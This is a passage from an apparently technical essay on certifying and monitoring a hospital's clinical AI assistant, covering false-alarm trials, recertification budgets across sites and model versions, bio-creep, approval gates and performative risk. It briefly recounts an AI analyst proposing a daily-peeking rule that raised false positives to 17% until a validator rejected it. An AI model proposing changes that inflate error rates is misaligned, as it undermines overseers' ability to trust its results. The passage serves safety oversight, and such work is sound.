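Before launch, the hospital should test the monitor on data it knows to be unproblematic. Han and Qu recommend reporting the number of alarms on such data and testing the deployed code over the full length of a run. With δ = 10%, an alarm in 11 or more of 60 independent trial runs would be good evidence that the guarantee does not hold. The hospital should replay its logs in their original order, with the weekly updates and the automatic response switched on. Shuffling the logs would make the data exchangeable and remove the dependence that can break the guarantee. In Han and Qu's experiments, the monitor that later fired in every run would have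 passed a trial on exchangeable scores.

False alarms will happen even if the trial goes well, so the response should do limited harm when the alarm is wrong. Automatic retraining is a poor response because it changes the system being monitored and can worsen a model that was working well. Withholding answers, or sending every draft to a pharmacist first, takes time but cannot make the model worse. Further alarms during a pause should have no effect. Trakas and colleagues build a similar fallback into their robot controller, which uses a cautious margin, validated in advance, until the data support a smaller one. A stricter release threshold may not be a safe fallback for the hospital, because a bad update can corrupt the confidence scores at every threshold.

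Releases should resume only after a new certificate. A fall in the alarm's wealth isn't enough, since relying on it would again treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. During the pause, the verifier keeps checking withheld drafts, and certification restarts from a wealth of 1, using only verdicts on drafts written after the alarm. Each new attempt gets a smaller share of δ, as in the scheduled restarts of Khosravi and Huo. With their shares, the evidence for a single threshold must reach 66 after the first alarm and 592 after the fifth. If the true error rate is 3%, reaching these levels takes about 860 and 1,300 drafts, respectively, with the best constant bet.

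The hospital can then estimate how often false alarms will make the assistant unavailable. If false alarms occur once every 10,000 answers and each pause lasts 860 drafts, the assistant is out of service for about 8% of all questions. Repairs or a replacement model would lengthen a pause. The next section discusses approving a new version.

Trakas and colleagues also certify against a stricter limit than the one they need, so that the risk can rise somewhat afterwards without becoming unacceptable. If the hospital certified against 4% instead of 5%, the risk could later rise by a full percentage point and stay within 5%, but the first pause would last about 2,900 drafts, or a month.

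## Many sites and successive versions: whose risk is being averaged

With certificates and alarms, the hospital loses useful answers while the assistant waits for certification and during every pause. An operator who needs only the average error rate over many hospitals to comply can release more answers and start sooner. Whether the extra caution is worth the lost answers depends on who is harmed by the errors.

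### The argument for judging a single run

Khosravi and Huo's argument assumes that the harm of a bad run falls on one hospital, that the hospital cannot offset it against good runs elsewhere, and that later good results cannot undo a breach. If all three assumptions hold, the hospital needs a limit on the chance that its own run ever exceeds 5%.

A breach of contract harms one hospital, but the clinical harm falls on patients. A patient's risk is the chance that the answer used in their care is wrong. That chance is 5.5% in the third section's system with many runs at 5.5% and some refusals. In the system with the rare faulty update, it is 5.9% if all runs are equally long. A patient should therefore slightly prefer the first system, even though it breaches its contract in nine runs out of ten and the second does so in only one out of twenty.

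Data rules stop the hospital from exporting its records, but it can still pool its financial losses through insurance, because an insurer needs to know only whether the hospital breached its contract. Insurance can spread the financial penalty over many hospitals, but it doesn't protect patients or the hospital's reputation.

Whether a breach is irreversible depends on the wording of the contract. A bad first week breaches a continuous cap whatever follows, but if the rate is only reviewed quarterly, later correct answers can bring it back to 5% before the review. Even a continuous cap lets earlier good results offset later bad ones. After 10,000 answers with 300 errors, the assistant could give 200 wrong answers in a row and the running error rate would still be only 4.9%. A hospital that fears clusters of errors should add a separate limit, such as a cap on errors per week.

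Khosravi and Huo think a spike of five percentage points in the first thousand outputs is plausible for a small specialist model. Their theorem would allow it, since its slack after 1,000 releases is still about 6 points, according to the estimate in the fourth section.

They also argue that there is no population of hospitals to average over when the contract concerns one hospital. But a violation probability is also an average, taken over runs that could have occurred. It suits this hospital because it counts each run only as a breach or not, as the contract does.

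### Who can rely on an average

Suppose a vendor supplies the assistant to 200 similar hospitals. If the vendor pays compensation for each wrong answer, its costs depend on the error rate pooled over all hospitals. If it pays a penalty for each breached contract, its costs depend on the expected number of breaches, which is 200 times the violation probability. An insurer can base its premium on the expected payout, but its reserves must also cover bad years. A regulator has reason to look at both the national error rate and the worst hospitals.

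An average across hospitals is also much quicker to certify than a single hospital's error rate. The 200 hospitals together produce 20,000 answers a day, at a hundred each. If the vendor may collect the verdicts, it can certify a pooled error rate of 3.8% after about 3,000 answers, using the best constant bet and the evidence level of 150 from the sixth section. That takes less than four hours, while it would take a month at a single hospital with the same error rate. But the pooled rate can hide large differences between hospitals, since it is also 3.8% if 180 hospitals have an error rate of 2% and 20 have a rate of 20%.

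Withholding the assistant's answers for a month also harms patients if clinicians without it would get more than 5% of the same questions wrong. Khosravi and Huo prove that, as long as safe thresholds stay safe, the number of answers their method withholds unnecessarily has a limit that does not grow with the length of the run. A hospital that never updates its model goes through this unnecessary withholding once, but one that recertifies after every update goes through it each time.

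### Two hundred hospitals

If each of the 200 hospitals has a 5% chance of a violation, the vendor should expect 10 violations. If the hospitals are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^200, or 99.996%, even though the 5% risk looks reasonable to each hospital.

To keep the chance of any violation at or below 5%, the vendor can divide it by 200, which gives δ = 0.00025 for each hospital. This works even if the hospitals are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the individual chances. The table assumes one candidate threshold per hospital, with a true error rate of 3%, and treats a wrong certificate as the only cause of a violation.

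| What the vendor accepts | δ per hospital | Evidence needed (1/δ) | Natural logarithm | Answers needed to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expected violations | 5% | 20 | 3.0 | 610 |
| 1 expected violation | 0.5% | 200 | 5.3 | 1,080 |
| 5% chance of any violation | 0.025% | 4,000 | 8.3 | 1,700 |

Protection that is 200 times stricter takes less than three times as many answers. Evidence in an e-process grows by multiplication, so the number needed for certification depends on the logarithm of the required level. The slack in Khosravi and Huo's theorem also grows slowly as δ gets smaller. After 10,000 releases, its main term is about 40% larger at δ = 0.025% than at 5%.

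The hospitals are unlikely to be independent if they all run the same base model. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that a fault in the shared model puts all 200 above the target, and otherwise none exceeds it. The expected number of violations is still 10, but the vendor now faces either none or 200. An insurer with reserves for 20 violations would run short about 0.1% of the time if the hospitals were independent, but 5% of the time in this case. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the violations at any two hospitals raises the standard deviation of the number of violations from 3 to 14.

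A shared fault also limits what a small δ can achieve, because certification assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. If there is a 1% chance that a vendor update breaks this assumption everywhere and pushes hospitals over the limit, the chance of a violation is at least 1%, however strict the certificates were.

Pooling helps here. A fresh alarm needs about 285 answers, or about three days at one hospital, to detect an error rate of 8%. If the vendor first installs the update at ten hospitals and pools their verdicts, it can expect an alarm after about seven hours, by which time the ten hospitals will have received about 23 wrong answers in total and the update will not yet have reached the other 190.

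### Twenty versions

The same arithmetic applies to a single hospital over time, because each model update is another chance to approve a bad version. Suppose an approval test has a 5% chance of admitting a version that is worse than the hospital allows. If twenty such versions are tested independently, the chance of admitting at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A hospital that updates weekly would test twenty versions in less than five months. If only ten of the twenty are bad, the chance is 40%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula. If G bad updates each pass independently with probability η, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − η)^G, which approaches one as G grows.

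Expected risk does not accumulate in this way. If every version has an expected error rate of at most 5%, an answer picked at random from all twenty versions has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. An operator who needs only the average can therefore use the same 5% limit for every version.

To limit the chance of ever approving a bad version, the operator can divide a lifetime budget δ among the versions. A common schedule gives version j the share

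δ_j = 6δ / (π²j²).

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With a lifetime budget of 5%, the first version gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the twentieth 0.0076%. Certifying a threshold with a 3% error rate therefore takes about 715 answers for the first version and about 1,940 for the twentieth. The schedule covers any number of versions, but weekly updates would leave the hospital too little time for testing, as with weekly recertification in the sixth section.

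*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which deals with AI-proposed changes to the formal rules that a system must follow, proves that the guarantee from a budget of this kind holds however the AI that proposes the candidates was designed or trained. The operator must set each version's share by the time it selects the candidate, and must fix the candidate before seeing any result of its certification test. Obligations that began under an old version also stay with that version. For the hospital, a late verdict would therefore count towards the version that drafted the answer.

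*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies the idea to an AI agent that edits its own instructions and settings. The agent runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds, and adopts an edit only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement supports it. Once the budget runs out, the agent keeps its current version.

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) instead limits the expected number of updates that make a system worse. This average is more useful than a mean error rate because a small enough limit also bounds the chance of any bad update. If the expected number is at most 0.05, that chance is at most 5%, because each run with a bad update adds at least 1 to the total being averaged. With a limit of 2, every run could have a bad update.

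Zhou and colleagues plan the update dates in advance, as a manufacturer might under the US Food and Drug Administration's change-control plans for AI-enabled medical devices. In their approximation, the best waiting time between updates is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio of improvement. If that ratio halves, the best wait is four times as long. The schedule relies on estimates from many past training histories, so a hospital with one short history would have trouble using it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that errors in the estimates can push the true number of bad updates over the budget.

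### Decline through acceptable steps

Successive versions can also get worse even when every approval test result is correct. These tests often check whether a new version is "not inferior", meaning worse than the previous one by no more than a set margin. Suppose the assistant starts with an error rate of 3% and each update may add up to half a percentage point. Four updates that each add the full half point bring the rate to 5%, and twenty bring it to 13%.

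In drug trials, this is known as bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A new version was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

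In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from step to step. Each step was acceptable on its own, but two successive steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity, averaged over 50 repetitions. Specificity was almost the same.

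| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Rapid improvement: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each candidate only with the latest version allowed the steady decline. Comparing it only with the original stopped the decline, but after the software had improved, this rule allowed later versions to lose much of the gain. The policy that compared each candidate with every approved version avoided both problems, but it caused delays that lowered average sensitivity by about 2 points when improvements came quickly.

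The error budget in this policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points, not over the lifetime of the software, so the limit adds up to more than 2 over the 200 time points of the first simulation. Feng and colleagues chose a window because a lifetime budget would leave later tests with too little power, a problem known as alpha-death. They also describe a more lenient policy for operators who want improvement on average and can tolerate occasional drops. It adds to the budget whenever a version proves clearly better. For indefinite protection, they suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

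All of this assumes a stable population. In simulations of models whose ranking kept changing, the policy with the error budget finished at a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating.

### How recent approval gates performed

Sun and colleagues largely avoid the shortage of data by using simulated data. They study AI analysts that make statistical decisions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original or whether a new feature increases sales. An error is a false positive, and the target error rate is 5%. They apply their procedure to each proposed version.

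1. The validator freezes the version, so that nobody can adapt it to the test data.
2. It simulates new datasets from a range of scenarios in which the correct decision is negative.
3. It computes an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate in each scenario, using that update's share of a lifetime budget of 0.5%.
4. It deploys the version only if every bound is at most 4.52%.

The stricter limit of 4.52% leaves room for the effect of wrong approvals. Even if a wrongly approved version always made an error, the overall chance of error in a decision would be at most 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005, which is just under 5%. The procedure therefore limits both the chance of ever deploying a bad version and the average error of each decision.

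In the experiments, a language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and each deployment rule had 20 runs. The table shows how many runs ever deployed a version with a false positive rate above 5%.

| Deployment rule | Drug studies | Product experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Deploy if power improves | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Test every update on the same stored benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
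| Learn then Test, with a fixed menu of versions | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| New simulated data and a lifetime budget | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. Compared with an ideal rule that knew each version's error rate, the new procedure kept 82% of the power in the drug studies and 96% in the product experiments. Learn then Test kept 52% and 80%, because it could not include decision rules invented after the start. In one run, the analyst proposed checking the sales data every day, which raised the false positive rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this, the analyst designed a rule that stopped early only on very strong evidence.

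Twenty runs without a violation show only that the violation probability is probably below 14%, so the 0.5% figure rests on the theorem, which covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug studies, the deployed versions exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, with a maximum of 5.8%. Later updates also need more data. By the paper's formula, a version that is one point better than required needs about 24,000 simulated datasets per scenario if it is the first update and 41,000 if it is the tenth. A hospital waiting for real questions cannot collect that many, although a simulator can generate them.

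Hang Yu's *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) tests a gate for promoting robot-control models that an AI agent trains and evaluates without supervision. In simulations with two equally good models, an ordinary significance test repeated after every 100 trials promoted the new one in 16.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% for an e-process.

But fewer false promotions did not lead to better choices when Hang Yu compared several ways of selecting among eight successive versions of one model. Taking the last version gave a success rate of 60.0% on tasks kept aside for testing, compared with 53.9% for the e-process gate and 50.0% for a stricter gate that made only 0.001 false promotions per run. The model had improved steadily during training, which favours taking the last version, and we cannot tell from one training history what would happen with a model that gets worse late in training.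 The e-process also needs both models to start from the same initial conditions in each trial. When differences in test conditions affected the two models separately, its false promotion rate rose to between 12% and 51%.

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studies when a retrained network attack detector should replace the current one. The simplest gate it studies tests both detectors on 32 labelled examples and switches if the new one does at least as well. On one benchmark, compared with never updating, always switching lowered accuracy by 1.64 points, while using the gate raised it by 0.79 points.

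Most of the harm came from the set-up, which gave the new detectors a quarter of the old detector's training data and made them use its data preparation. Once each new detector had its own data preparation, always switching gained 1.03 points on the same benchmark. With equal amounts of training data as well, the gate had no detectable average benefit; a gate is most useful when bad candidates are common. In thirteen replays of real traffic in its original order, always switching never did worse overall than never updating.

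The runs behind this study's averages also varied widely. In a repetition of the original set-up, always switching lost 4.95 points on average, but the median run lost 2.4 points and seven of the thirty lost more than ten. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also built a stricter gate that can postpone a decision and has a lifetime error budget. Its guarantee limits the chance of wrongly finding the new detector better on the test examples, but does not cover future accuracy, because the traffic may change after the switch.

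### When releasing answers changes the questions

A deployment can change the cases that come next, an effect researchers call performative. If the hospital loosens its threshold and the assistant starts answering more questions, clinicians may bring it harder ones. If they do, the error rate measured under the old threshold will understate the rate under the new one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, define the risk of a threshold q as the expected loss on the cases that arrive when q is in use. Their method starts from a threshold that is certain to be safe, for example one that releases nothing, and loosens it in steps. At each step, the operator collects new cases under the current threshold q_old and moves to the loosest threshold q for which

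estimated risk at q + margin for sampling error + τ·(q_old − q) ≤ α.

A larger q is stricter here. The last term allows for the possibility that moving the threshold may change the cases. Suppose the estimated risk at the new threshold is 2%, the sampling margin is 1 percentage point and the target is 5%. With τ = 0.5, the threshold can move by at most 0.04. The procedure stops when the steps become too small.

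With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold used during the run has a true risk within the target. This protects a single run, but the operator must choose a τ at least as large as the strongest possible reaction to a threshold change, and the strength of that reaction is usually unknown. The method also assumes that the cases depend only on the current threshold. If clinicians get used to the assistant gradually, data collected soon after a change will understate its effect. The loss must also never rise as the threshold gets stricter, a requirement that suits errors per question better than errors per released answer.

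Li and colleagues tested the method on credit applications. The system approved low-risk applicants automatically, and the simulated applicants lowered their risk scores whenever doing so would get them approved. The target for wrong approvals was 30%, and each step used 2,000 new cases. The theory required a τ of up to 1.38, but the final risk also stayed within the target at some smaller values, including 0.5. Larger values of τ made the procedure safer but slower.

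Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address changes caused by a new version of the model. Their method limits how much more likely the new version can be than a trusted old version to give any particular answer, and uses data from the old version to set that limit. This works because the operator can calculate exactly how the two versions differ, but it assumes that the questions stay the same. The guarantee covers expected risk, so a vendor with many separately calibrated hospitals could rely on it for the average, but it does not protect any one hospital from an unlucky calibration set.
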